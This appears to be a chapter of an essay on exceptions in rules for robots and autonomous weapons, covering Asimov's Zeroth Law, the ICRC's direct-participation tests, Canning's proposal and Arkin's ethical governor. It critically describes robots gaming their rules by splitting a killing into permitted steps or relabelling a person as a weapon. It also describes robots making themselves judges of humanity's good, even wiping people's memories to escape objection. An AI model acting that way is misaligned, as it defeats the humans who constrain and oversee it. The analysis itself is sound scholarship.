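The falling weight is dangerous because the robot can split one killing into two steps. First it lets go of the weight, which injures nobody as long as the robot can still catch it. Then it lets the weight fall, because catching it would be a rescue, which the modified robot has no duty to attempt. Neither step breaks the rule, even though the person underneath dies and the robot itself created the situation in which the exception applies.

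A weapon that flies for several minutes raises the same problem. Suppose a robot launches a slow missile at an empty barracks and can divert it until the last ten seconds. A family then walks in to shelter from the rain. If the robot's rule covers only the decision to launch, it doesn't require the robot to divert the missile. The law of war also covers the time after launch. Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, published by the ICRC, explains that those responsible must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not legitimate.

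The engineers could have written a much narrower exception, because the robots needed to stay out of low-level radiation only while the people in it were within their safe exposure time. Limiting the exception to that hazard and period would have saved the robots while still requiring them to catch falling weights. Clarke takes the story as evidence that putting only part of the laws into a robot is risky, and that somebody has to audit what each robot actually contains.

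### The Zeroth Law

In 1985 Asimov put a new law, the Zeroth Law, above the other three. It forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. The first law, which until then had no exception, gained one: "unless this would violate the Zeroth Law of Robotics". Asimov was addressing a real problem. Clarke explains that a strict reading of the old first law would require a robot to protect one person even if doing so put the survival of humanity at risk, for instance from a deadly virus.

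The new clause makes each person's safety depend on a judgement about humanity as a whole. In the novel, a human roboticist objects by asking the robot, "Can you point to humanity?" An injury to humanity is much harder to identify than an injury to one person, which anyone can see. One of the robots admits that the new law replaces the individuals and certainties of the old one with "vague groups and probabilities".

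An exception that lets a robot kill people to protect humanity leaves individuals with little protection. Suppose the robot counts lives, and there are 8 billion people. Killing one person is then justified if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than one in 8 billion. Nobody can estimate a risk that finely. If the robot's estimate is wrong by one in a million, its count of expected deaths is wrong by 8,000. If protecting humanity takes strict priority, the robot doesn't weigh lives against each other at all, because any reduction in the danger to humanity, however small, outranks the lives of any number of people whose deaths do not count as harm to humanity.

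The robots also appoint themselves as judges. They formulate the Zeroth Law and then adopt it because they think they can handle its difficulties better than anyone else. Clarke notes that the revised laws would allow a telepathic robot in the later novels to make people forget that it can read minds, on the grounds that the knowledge would harm them. This would take the knowledge away from the people best placed to object to the robot's decisions.

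Asimov anticipated this problem in an earlier novel, where his detective sourly rephrases the first law so that a robot may not hurt a human "unless he can think of a way to prove" that it is for the person's ultimate good. Under that version, the better a robot is at making arguments, the less the law protects people. A military clause such as "unless the attack will shorten the war" has much the same defect, since someone who wants to attack can nearly always argue that it will.

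### Why rules need exceptions

Removing every exception would not improve the rule, at least for a robot that has to do anything difficult. If a mugger attacks a woman and she picks up a brick, a robot that may not let any human come to harm might have to hold her arm to stop her from hitting him. Clarke points out that the first law gives a robot no way to tell a good person from a bad one, even when it can tell who attacked whom. The law also doesn't address one terrorist who threatens many lives. If two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one, it may freeze and save neither.

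Asimov's stories introduce exceptions quietly. In one, a machine may harm a person only minimally, and only to save a greater number of people. This clause is fairly careful because it limits both the amount of harm and its purpose. Robots could also settle such cases by using weights or comparing total harm, as the robots that add up points do. But with a written exception, people can read beforehand when their protection ends, and a court can ask afterwards whether the condition was met.

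Another exception is implicit in the word "injure". A character in *The Naked Sun* complains that roboticists have left out a qualification, and that the first law really forbids only what a robot does "to its knowledge". Some such limit is unavoidable, because no robot can avoid harm it can't foresee. But the limit rewards ignorance, because a robot with a worse camera knows of fewer people in a building and so breaks the rule less often when it destroys the building. The limit is tolerable only if there is also a duty to check who might be harmed. The law of war imposes such a duty by requiring all feasible precautions to verify a target before attacking it.

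### How the law of war keeps its exceptions narrow

Civilians can lose their immunity from attack under an exception clause. Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, protects them "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

The treaty does not define "direct part". Boothby (2010) identifies three open questions: which activities count, who is a civilian, and how long the loss of protection lasts. The ICRC worked on these questions from 2003 to 2008 and held five meetings of 40 to 50 legal experts each, but the experts still disagreed on important points. Melzer's guidance, which came out of this process, gives the ICRC's own view and does not bind states.

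On that view, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three tests together:

1. It is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
2. It causes that harm directly, or it is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
3. Its specific purpose is to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

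Because the tests are joined by "and", a civilian must meet all of them to fall within the exception, so each one narrows it. A civilian who loads bombs onto an aircraft for a particular attack on a military target is taking a direct part, even if the aircraft leaves the next day. Moving the same bombs to a storehouse for unspecified future use does not count as taking a direct part. Making, smuggling and hiding weapons would usually fall outside the exception too.

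The third test also blocks one way of creating the condition on purpose. A villager who shoots a soldier to defend his family from an unlawful attack is not taking a direct part in hostilities. Without that limit, a unit could attack a village illegally, wait for the villagers to fight back and then claim they are lawful targets.

The words "for such time as" limit how long the exception lasts. A farmer who plants a bomb by a road one night loses his protection when he sets out with the bomb, and regains it once he has hidden his equipment and gone back to other activities. If he does it again, he loses protection again. Lawyers call this the "revolving door", and Melzer defends it as an integral part of the law, because even a man who has fought several times might not fight again. Some of the experts thought the exception already lasted too long, and feared that counting the journey home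 would invite unnecessary killings.

People who join an organised armed group lose protection for much longer. *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017), an article on the US Law of War Manual, summarises the ICRC's position that someone who takes on a continuous combat function gives up civilian status, and that an enemy may attack him at any time until he effectively withdraws. The ICRC considers this fair to both sides because soldiers can also be attacked at any time. A robot that wrongly labels a man a member of an armed group may therefore expose him to attack for months, including while he is asleep, whereas one that wrongly detects a hostile act may expose him for an hour.

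When there is doubt, people are presumed to be protected. The presumption of civilian status in Article 50(1) covers doubt about who somebody is, and Melzer applies the same default to doubt about what a civilian is doing. The general rule holds until the requirements for the exception are met, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to attack. It is less clear how certain an attacker must be. The standard is lower than in a criminal trial and depends on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. As in the checkpoint calculation, a robot standing alone should therefore need more certainty than one beside soldiers.

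Some restraints remain even when an exception is justified. Melzer argues that a person's loss of protection does not entitle attackers to kill him without further considerations, and that they may use no more force than a legitimate military purpose requires. This limit on force was among the most disputed parts of the guidance. Some experts held that forces may kill such a person only if they cannot capture him, while others denied any duty to capture rather than kill.

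The ICRC's *Article 19* (1949), which gives the wording of the Fourth Geneva Convention, sets out a longer procedure for hospitals. A civilian hospital keeps its protection unless somebody uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian duties. The attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit in all appropriate cases, and the hospital must have ignored it. The article also says that treating wounded soldiers is not a harmful act, and neither is the presence of small arms taken from them and not yet handed in. A robot that treated a rifle seen in a ward as proof of misuse would therefore get the law wrong.

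The weak point is the word "reasonable". An attacker who gives a hospital one hour to move 40 patients on ventilators has almost guaranteed that the warning will go unheeded. Requiring a reasonable time limit prevents this only if somebody checks the limit, and during the fighting the attacker is usually the first to judge whether it is reasonable. Chatham House reported that at least 94 per cent of the hospitals in Gaza had been damaged or destroyed. That is a reason not to expect too much from careful wording alone, although the figure doesn't show how many attacks met the conditions, or even how many were aimed at hospitals.

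### Whether a machine can apply these limits

Logicians call a rule defeasible if it holds by default but can be overridden. Such a rule is simple to program. The robot marks each person as protected, removes the mark only when all three tests are met, and restores it when the act ends. But a programmer can reverse the default without changing the rule's wording. "Hold fire unless you can prove the exception" and "fire unless you can prove protection" produce the same behavior when the robot has complete information. If fog covers the lens and the robot can prove neither, it holds fire under the first version but shoots under the second.

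Each limit has a part that a program can handle and a part that calls for judgement:

| Limit | What a program can do | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Restore protection when the act is over | Decide when the act is over |
| Warning | Send it and record the time | Decide whether people heard it and how long they need |
| Burden of proof | Hold fire until every test is met | Decide whether the evidence meets a test |
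| Default in doubt | Treat missing information as doubt | Decide how much doubt is too much |

Machines can apply a narrow exception very well if its condition is physical. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) describe an F-16 system that prevents crashes into the ground. The pilot has control unless a collision is about to happen. The software then takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It waits until after a human pilot would have reacted, so it seldom intervenes unnecessarily. The F-16 fleet received the system in 2014, and Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots.

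A machine can measure the aircraft's speed and distance to the ground, but whether a man with a shovel is burying a bomb or a water pipe depends on his purpose. Melzer makes this slightly easier for a machine by requiring attackers to infer the purpose from objectively verifiable facts. But he also warns that the relevant circumstances are too many to describe in abstract terms, which is what a programmer would need to do, and that his examples cannot replace a careful assessment at the time and place.

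The tests can also fail by protecting too much. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) discusses civilians who use AI in cyber operations. The ICRC's test of direct causation allows only one causal step between the act and the harm. If a civilian releases a group of autonomous AI agents that then attack an army's networks, the harm is more than one step from his act. Under the test he therefore keeps his protection, as scientists and weapons workers do, although he has launched an attack. The article argues that this result is hard to reconcile with the test's purpose. A robot that followed the test's wording would make the same mistake in every such case.

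According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an autonomous military system may act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. The machine that the rule restrains then also judges whether the exception applies, using tests that its own side wrote. *Meaningful human command* (2023) reports that the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that select human targets and apply force to them, which would rule this out when the targets are people.

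To keep some of the robot's speed, a designer could let it restore protection by itself, for example by cancelling an attack when a man drops his rifle, but require a human operator to decide when someone loses protection. This would prevent a software error from starting an exception, but the operator could still misjudge the man or act in bad faith. The robot also could not begin an attack while the radio link is down, which is when an army most wants an autonomous weapon.

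## Canning's proposal that machines target weapons and people target people

John S. Canning, a chief engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, made the proposal in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, a briefing that was public by April 2007. Under his plan, an armed machine could find and destroy enemy weapons on its own, but a human operator would have to take control before it targeted a person.

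In September 2003 the centre hosted a meeting about arming uncrewed systems to fire without an operator. Canning (2009), in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!*, recalls that the engineers invited Navy and Pentagon lawyers because they expected the law to be a major problem. Forces kept an operator in charge of firing to avoid killing somebody by accident, so every armed machine needed a person. In his briefing, Canning calls this a "performance- and cost-killer" for using such machines in large numbers.

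### Disarming the enemy first

An attack on a weapon would go roughly like this:

1. The machine searches the battlefield with radar and infrared sensors and identifies weapons as weapons.
2. It warns the enemy, for example through a long-range loudspeaker, that his weapon is a target, so that he can abandon it.
3. It uses non-lethal means to separate him from the weapon. Canning suggests Active Denial, a beam that heats the skin painfully.
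4. It destroys the weapon with a gun, a missile or directed energy.
5. It keeps its sensor data, in case the enemy tricked it into killing someone it shouldn't have.

The enemy can then abandon his weapon and live, or keep using it and die.

Canning set out the permitted targets in two tables. The first gives the legal position that forces may attack objects, people, or both when they are military objectives. The second removes people from the autonomous machine's list. The machine may target a fighter's rifle but not the fighter, and it must leave an unarmed fighter alone even where the law would allow an attack. An operator who needs to kill an unarmed commander would use a "Dial-a-Level" control to switch the machine from autonomy to remote operation.

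Other parts of the briefing conflict with the warning. Canning wanted the machine's weapons to stay inside the enemy's "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), that is, to act faster than the enemy can respond. A soldier who hears a warning needs time to understand it, put down his weapon and get clear. If that takes eight seconds and the machine waits three, he cannot comply in time.

The slide on protecting the machine has a second gap. If somebody shoots at the machine, hostile intent is "already established" and its defences may "kill the source". The slide doesn't specify whether the source is the gun or the gunner, or whether an operator must agree. Canning expected his machines to draw fire, so this provision could cover a large share of their fights.

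### Phalanx, Aegis and the Captor mine

Canning argued that his plan already had legal precedent. The Phalanx gun, in service on US ships since 1980, automatically detects, tracks and fires at anti-ship missiles and aircraft at short range. Aegis, the combat system on the *Vincennes*, has an "Auto-Special" mode that can handle an air attack from first detection to checking whether the target is destroyed. The Captor mine, in use from 1979 to 2000, listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and launched a homing torpedo. He also listed Patriot and a version of the Tomahawk missile that searched for ships over the horizon.

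Each of these systems targets, in his phrase, "either the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer", and any deaths are a secondary consequence. Phalanx targets the arrow, and can destroy an incoming missile without killing a crew because nobody is aboard. But the Captor mine targeted the bow, a submarine that may have a hundred people in it, and gave them no chance to abandon ship. Captor is a precedent for attacking objects automatically, though hardly for disarming people without killing them.

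Canning's comparison with landmines is more helpful. Anti-personnel mines cause far more controversy than anti-tank mines, which he takes as a sign that the problem is targeting people. Yet he also writes that the core of the problem is the design of anti-personnel mines, which keeps them lethal for decades. Anti-tank mines can also stay in the ground for decades, so persistence alone doesn't explain the difference. His point about targeting people looks stronger than his explanation of it.

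### The rifle in a soldier's hands

Canning's rule would let machines target a rifle, but somebody is usually holding it. Canning quotes Major R. Craig Burton, a US Air Force officer at a military law school, who said that in many situations forces could target the person holding a gun, the gun or both, and that "legally there's no difference". The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* inferred that a robot could decide on its own to destroy an AK-47, kill the man holding it and count him as collateral damage. Canning doesn't draw this conclusion, but nothing in his rule prevents such an attack.

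Suppose the software detects a fighter with a rifle 200 metres away. The machine must wait for an operator if the software records the target as "person", but may fire if it records "rifle". The same shot would kill the man in either case. Firing at the "rifle" doesn't break the permission rule, because the rule depends on the label and not on who is likely to be killed. It doesn't require an exception clause either, because the rule never applies. A programmer could produce the same result without dishonesty, by listing weapons as targets and forgetting about the people carrying them.

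A rule based on consequences would close the gap. If the machine needed an operator's permission before any shot with more than a 5% chance of killing someone, relabelling the target would make no difference. But the machine would then also need permission to fire at a crewed tank, which would undo much of the reduction in operators that Canning wanted.

Burton's remark is sound when forces may lawfully attack the fighter anyway. Strictly, his death isn't collateral damage, because he is not a civilian. The distinction between targeting a weapon and targeting its holder matters legally when the holder is protected. Forces may not attack a soldier who surrenders by holding out his rifle, although the rifle is still enemy equipment. Burton's qualifier, "in many situations", allows for this case, but a machine that looks only for rifles would still fire on him.

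jakosc (2007), in *New Laws of Robotics Proposed for US Kill-Bots*, passed the Register's story on to the discussion site Slashdot, where a reader compared it to a tale about human gunners. Supposedly, the US military may use .50-calibre guns only against equipment, and so counts an enemy's clothing and flashlight as equipment. Other readers called this a myth, since no treaty bans using such guns on people. The exchange is no evidence of what any army does, but it does show how far relabelling could go, because nearly everyone on a battlefield is wearing or carrying something that belongs to an army.

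### Is the holder's death a side effect?

Canning's "secondary consequence" resembles the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm that he foresees but does not intend. In its usual form it has four conditions:

- the act is permissible in itself;
- the person intends only the good effect;
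- the bad effect is not his means to the good one;
- the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

In war, the doctrine mostly concerns civilians, since soldiers may intentionally kill enemy fighters. Canning's machines are not supposed to target people, and the doctrine helps test whether they meet that standard. Software has no intentions in the relevant sense, so the test applies to the people who design and deploy it.

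If the man drops his rifle and runs, and the commander is content to destroy the rifle and let him go, then the man's death was no part of the plan. The warnings and heat beams suggest that Canning would have been content with that. But rifles are cheap and easy to replace, so destroying one achieves little unless it also takes a fighter out of the battle. If the commander would not fire a missile at the same rifle lying unattended in a ditch, then the rifle was never his main target, and killing the man was the means. That conclusion does not follow if the man is shooting at somebody, because breaking the rifle stops the shots whether or not he survives.

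Canning's proposal also faces the problem of closeness. Philippa Foot discussed explorers trapped in a cave by a fat man stuck in the entrance. If they used dynamite to clear the way, it would be ridiculous for them to claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces and merely foresaw his death. It is nearly as ridiculous to claim to target only a rifle when shooting through it into the man holding it against his chest, though less so because he can put the rifle down. The distinction between the man and his weapon exists only in the machine's software unless the machine gives him time to do that before it fires.

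On the traditional view, a side effect does not become an aim just because it is nearly certain, but its likelihood does affect the fourth condition. If a shot at a rifle has a 95% chance of killing the person holding it, the benefit must justify almost as much expected harm as a certain death, and destroying one rifle rarely does. Michael Walzer added that attackers must try to reduce the harm they foresee, even at some risk to themselves. For a robot standing alone, that risk is mostly to equipment, so there is little excuse for skipping the warning.

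### Crewed vehicles and defence against missiles

Canning's rule gives people in vehicles less protection than people on foot. An operator has to approve an attack on one unarmed officer, but the machine may destroy a tank and its crew of four without approval. Vehicles are easier to identify than fighters, which makes mistakes less likely, but this does not protect a crew whose vehicle the machine has identified correctly. The warning also helps some crews more than others. Soldiers can climb out of a tank, while a pilot flying low may not survive ejecting.

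The Register objected that in air defence, radar would have trouble telling a crewed jet from a missile, and that defenders might not survive the wait for a human answer. The first objection does not count against Canning's rule as he framed it, because a jet is also a weapon and the machine needs no permission to target it. But it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes the rule will spare people, since the machine cannot tell whether it is about to kill a pilot.

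The objection about time is hard to answer. Canning quotes an account of Patriot in which the radar detects a missile 50 miles away, approaching at about a mile a second, which leaves about 50 seconds. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and asking for their approval did not save the aircraft. At shorter ranges there is no time to ask. A missile flying at 300 metres a second reaches a ship from 3 kilometres away in 10 seconds. Crews usually keep guns like Phalanx under manual control and switch to automatic only when there are too many threats to handle, and they can override the gun to stop it. This limits how often the gun could shoot down a pilot by mistake, but doesn't make it any better at recognising one.

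### Where the rule works

The best defence of Canning's proposal is that it works for weapons that nobody is in or holding. A machine can destroy a missile, an uncrewed launcher or an abandoned howitzer without killing its operators, so calling the weapon the target does not disguise an attack on people. The Register itself noted that many enemy systems would be robots, and the rule becomes more useful as their number grows. Even for crewed weapons, a soldier who gets a real chance to leave is better off than under the law of war, which generally lets an enemy kill him without warning.

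This suggests a narrower rule, under which a machine may autonomously attack a weapon only if no person is in it, holding it or close enough to be hurt. The machine would have to detect people, which is still difficult but easier than determining whether someone is a fighter. If it detects a person who isn't there, the error usually leaves a target unattacked rather than causing a death.

Counter-drone guns are the clearest application, because small attack drones have no crew. People underneath may still be hit by stray rounds or falling wreckage. Similarly, active protection systems, which Canning wanted on his machines, shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle. The rockets carry no people, but the fragments could hit soldiers walking beside the vehicle.

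### The Red Cross limits on targets

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. It repeats the call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and would limit the rest to "military objectives by nature". These are objects whose military character is fairly stable, including weapons, tanks, fighter jets and warships. A civilian bus that carries troops for a day is a military objective only by use, and may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

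This is close to Canning's idea, though his tables cover any "thing" that is a military objective, which could include the bus. The ICRC also addresses relabelling better. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning weapons triggered by a person's presence, and any whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". A target profile is the pattern of shape, heat or movement that sets off a strike. A profile for a rifle moving at chest height and walking pace seems to represent a person, whatever the programmer calls it. Whether a profile of the rifle's shape alone does so is more arguable, since enemy weapons are on the ICRC's list of permitted objects. The ICRC complains that the draft text in the current talks contains neither the ban nor the limit.

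The table compares the two approaches. For the ICRC, "yes" means only that the type of target is allowed, because its other limits still apply.

| Target | Who is in it or holding it | May the machine attack alone? Canning | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile or drone | nobody | yes | yes |
| Abandoned howitzer | nobody | yes | yes |
| Tank or submarine | its crew | yes | yes |
| Bus carrying troops for a day | soldiers | unclear | no |
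| Rifle | a fighter | yes, if the rifle is the target | probably not |
| None, only an unarmed officer | not applicable | no | no |

The two approaches treat crews in much the same way. The ICRC's list of permitted targets includes armoured personnel carriers, which are built to carry soldiers. Soldiers would therefore be protected from autonomous attack on foot but not inside one of these vehicles. ICRC (2021) recognised that military targets with people inside could also raise ethical concerns, which might justify limits on weapons aimed at objects. The ICRC also argues that a machine cannot reliably recognise when a person is surrendering. The same problem arises with vehicles, because a tank still matches the profile of a tank when its crew is waving a white cloth from the hatch.

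The ICRC pays more attention to people near the target. Before activating the weapon, a commander must count the civilians who may be in or near anything it could strike, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* also suggests restricting use to situations where no civilians are present. Sharkey's *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) illustrates the risk to civilians with the Israeli Harpy, which circles until it detects a radar signal, checks a database to see whether the radar is friendly, and dives on it if not. The Harpy targets objects rather than people, as Canning wanted, but it cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school.

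## Arkin's ethical governor: prohibitions, obligations and a collateral damage table

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is software that checks a proposed attack against stored rules, including rules about what is near the target, before a robot may fire. Arkin built a prototype at Georgia Tech in 2009 with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan. The governor is probably the most complete engineering answer to how a military robot should rank its rules.

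The US Army Research Office funded the work. Communications of the ACM reports a grant of $300,000 over three years, less than Arkin had received for any earlier Defense Department project. He called it "a hard sell".

The governor is named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits. It sits between the robot's ordinary control software and the weapon. When the software proposes an action, such as bombing a convoy, the governor can allow it, change the weapon or the release position, or block it.

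### The order of the checks

The governor lets the robot fire only if the attack passes five checks in this order:

1. Someone has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists, and an operator has accepted responsibility.
2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. No prohibition applies. Most prohibitions come from the law of war, and the rules of engagement can add more.
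4. At least one obligation to fire applies. Obligations come from the mission's rules of engagement, for example "Enemy convoys must be engaged."
5. A search finds a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with an acceptable amount of collateral damage.

If an identified target surrenders or is wounded, the governor reclassifies him as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. When it blocks an attack for any other reason, it reports that reason so that the planning software or a commander can try something else.

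Written as logic, the robot may fire only if

D and not (F₁ or F₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …) and P,

where D means that the target is identified, each F is a prohibition that applies, each O is an obligation that applies, and P means that the search succeeded. Adding a prohibition can only reduce the cases in which the robot fires, and adding an obligation can only increase them. A commander who adds "engage any truck on the northern road" exposes more people to attack, but not anyone whom a prohibition covers.

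Prohibitions therefore have strict priority over orders, much as in Asimov's ranking, but they cover only the people and places protected by the law of war rather than all humans. The governor has no self-preservation rule, in keeping with Arkin's view that danger to the robot never excuses killing civilians.

The obligation check is more unusual. The law of war permits soldiers to attack many targets without requiring them to. Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot should use lethal force only where its rules of engagement oblige it to. If the mission's target list covers tanks and convoys, and a single enemy fuel truck drives past, the robot does not attack it, even though it lawfully could. An operator can then read in advance everything the robot might attack, which makes it easier to hold the operator responsible.

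The drawback is that the robot has no discretion to be merciful. A soldier who is permitted to shoot can still let a tank crew go if they are plainly driving home but have not surrendered. A robot with tanks on its list attacks them unless an operator intervenes.

### Rules stored as data

The prototype stores every rule as a record in the same format. This one protects cultural property:

| Field | Contents |
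|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Short description | No attacks near cultural property |
| Full description | An explanation that the ban covers buildings dedicated to religion, art or science, among others |
| Logical form | Target identified AND target near a cultural landmark |

Another field records the rule's class, such as proportionality or discrimination, which helps the software process the rules in order. The descriptions give the operator a reason in plain words when the governor blocks firing, but they do not affect the decision.

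The governor ignores any rule whose "active" flag is off. This lets staff keep one large set of rules and switch on those that apply to a given mission. The flag also marks operator overrides, so a prohibition can remain on the list but have no effect. Anyone inspecting the robot has to check the flags as well as the rules.

The governor stores rules from the law of war in long-term memory and rules for a particular mission in short-term memory. Changing the long-term rules requires permission from two people. Staff set a certainty threshold for each mission and a score for the target's importance, and either number can determine whether the robot kills someone.

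Missing information affects prohibitions and obligations differently. The governor works from a list of statements that other software supplies, such as "target within kill zone". If a village shrine is not on the robot's map, the list will not mention a cultural landmark, and the prohibition presumably counts as false and doesn't block the attack. If evidence for an obligation is missing, for example because the target hasn't been identified, the obligation stays unmet and the robot does not fire.

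The perception software gives each target a class, such as combatant, with a certainty λ (lambda). The certainty check permits an attack only if λ reaches a threshold τ (tau). Below the threshold, the robot could move to get a better view.

The certainty figure is too high where fighters are rarer than in the test pictures, as with the detector tested in a trench and then used at a checkpoint. If those pictures showed equal numbers of fighters and civilians, a man scored at 95% has only about a 16% chance of being a fighter at a checkpoint where one person in 100 is a fighter. His score would still pass a 90% threshold, so this check would not stop the attack.

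### The collateral damage table

If an attack passes the first four checks, the amount of collateral damage the governor allows depends on military necessity, which a person scores from 1 to 5.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 2 | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| 3 | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
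| 4 | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| 5 | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan called these values purely hypothetical. In the table, a one-point increase can decide whether an attack is allowed, although going from 3 to 4 changes nothing. An attack that would cause low collateral damage is forbidden at 1 and allowed at 2, even with the same bomb, target and people nearby.

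At level 5, the table allows any amount of collateral damage. The prohibitions still apply, so the robot may not bomb a hospital or a mosque, however important the target is. But the rules protecting hospitals and cultural property do not cover an ordinary block of flats. It depends on the table for protection, and at level 5 it has none. The law of war has no such level, because civilian deaths can be excessive even when the target is extremely valuable.

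The labels also need numbers. If "low" meant up to three civilian deaths per attack, ten attacks at level 2 could kill 30 civilians without any single attack exceeding the limit.

The search for a weapon works like this:

1. Take the most effective weapon for the target.
2. Try every release position that would destroy the target, and discard those that violate a prohibition.
3. Of the remaining positions, keep the one with the least expected harm, counting damaged buildings and casualties.
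4. If the table allows that much harm, attack. Otherwise repeat the search with the next most effective weapon, and block the attack if none is left.

The search finds the least harmful position for a weapon, but it may not find the least harmful attack, because it stops at the first weapon that passes and never evaluates a smaller one that might have killed no civilians. Once the expected harm is within the limit, it puts effectiveness ahead of reducing harm further. The limit is the same kind of threshold that lets a supply robot ignore very small risks, except that the ignored harm here can include a death.

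### The funeral and the convoy

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, a robot simulator. A simulated drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. Its orders were to attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two marked zones. No high-priority targets were in the area, so the team set military necessity at 2. To give the governor something to block, they made the drone's ordinary software propose an attack on every enemy it identified.

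In one scenario, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a permitted zone. The perception software identifies them, and the drone proposes an attack. But the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition in the record above applies. The governor blocks the attack without checking the obligations or the damage table, so raising necessity to 5 would not have changed the decision.

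Arkin and colleagues took this scenario from a September 2006 Associated Press report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor reached the same decision, which is reassuring but gives no evidence that it would do better than people.

The stored rule is also stricter than the law, which allows a cultural site to lose its protection if fighters use it for military purposes. The drone would not fire on snipers shooting from behind the gravestones. The prototype's hospital rule similarly leaves out the warning procedure for misused hospitals. Leaving out these exceptions is a mistake, but a safer one than including them in a robot that cannot judge them reliably.

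In the other scenario, the drone identifies an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition covers the convoy, and the obligation to engage convoys applies. The search rejects any position from which a bomb would damage the hospital, which is prohibited, or the flats, which would be too much collateral damage at level 2. It finds a position for a GBU-12 that damages neither building but may kill anyone in the taxi. The drone attacks because level 2 allows low collateral damage. The same attack would have been forbidden at level 1.

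The choice of weapon deserves more attention than the choice of position. In the team's invented figures, a GBU-12 has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and can kill civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire has a 20% chance and a radius of 20 feet. Because the bomb passes the damage table, the search never tries the missiles. If the taxi was more than 20 feet from the convoy, missiles could have spared the people in it. Four missiles, each with an independent 20% chance, would destroy the convoy with a probability of

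1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

A human commander might reasonably accept 59% instead of 90% to avoid killing a taxi driver, at least for a target this unimportant. The procedure cannot make that tradeoff because it never compares the two attacks.

The flats are also less safe than they seem. The bomb's radius is 500 feet for damaging buildings but 2,000 feet for killing civilians, so residents may still be within the lethal radius even if their building is outside the damage radius. The team nevertheless reported a possible death only in the taxi.

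The two demonstrations show that software can apply ranked rules in the intended order, stop an attack for a stated reason and adjust an attack that it allows. But in each one the enemy had already been correctly identified and the buildings correctly mapped, which are the hard parts in a real war. Two runs also give almost no information about reliability. The team designed the scenarios, but even if they had been a random sample of missions, two successes would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 78%.

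Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the ethical governor project had ended around 2010, that the team never intended to field the system, and that it was "just one way to do it".

### Overruling the governor

Before a mission, the operator enters his name, military number and latest training date into a companion program, the responsibility advisor. He picks a mission that a superior has approved, then reads and accepts its obligations one at a time, along with any prohibitions that have changed since his training. Finally, he types his name to accept responsibility.

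During the mission he can override the governor in either direction:

| Governor's decision | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | no | The robot cannot fire |
| Do not fire | yes | The robot can fire |
| Fire | no | The robot fires |
| Fire | yes | The robot cannot fire |

One person can stop an attack immediately, but forcing an attack that the governor has blocked takes two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. The program shows the operator each rule he would be breaking, makes him tick it off, and notifies military lawyers and international authorities if he goes ahead. Arkin and colleagues have in mind the case of "imminent catastrophe", the only one in which the philosopher Michael Walzer accepted breaking the law of war. They suggest that it may be wiser to leave the override out altogether.

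Two keys protect less than they appear to when one key-holder commands the other. A sergeant may find it hard to refuse once his captain has turned the other key. If both turn their keys, obedience to orders again ranks above the law, the ordering the governor was meant to prevent.

Both kinds of override in the table also carry a less obvious technical risk, because they use an operation called exclusive or, which reverses the governor's decision. Suppose an operator cancels an attack on a convoy, and the convoy then stops beside a mosque. The governor's own decision changes to "do not fire", and if the override is still on, it reverses that decision and permits firing. The two-person check would prevent this only if the software repeated it every time the governor's decision changed. A stop command that always blocks the weapon would be safer.

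Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, reports a survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and members of the public. It found that 59% thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, and 56% objected to such a robot taking human life in open warfare or covert operations. The sample was far from representative, since the typical respondent was a man in his 20s or 30s from the United States or Western Europe who liked technology, and only 11% of respondents were women.

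### Target recognition is assumed

Sharkey calls the governor a "back-end system", meaning it depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody has yet built. It has no sensors of its own and cannot distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". If the perception software labels a farmer as a combatant, the governor will apply its rules for combatants to the farmer.

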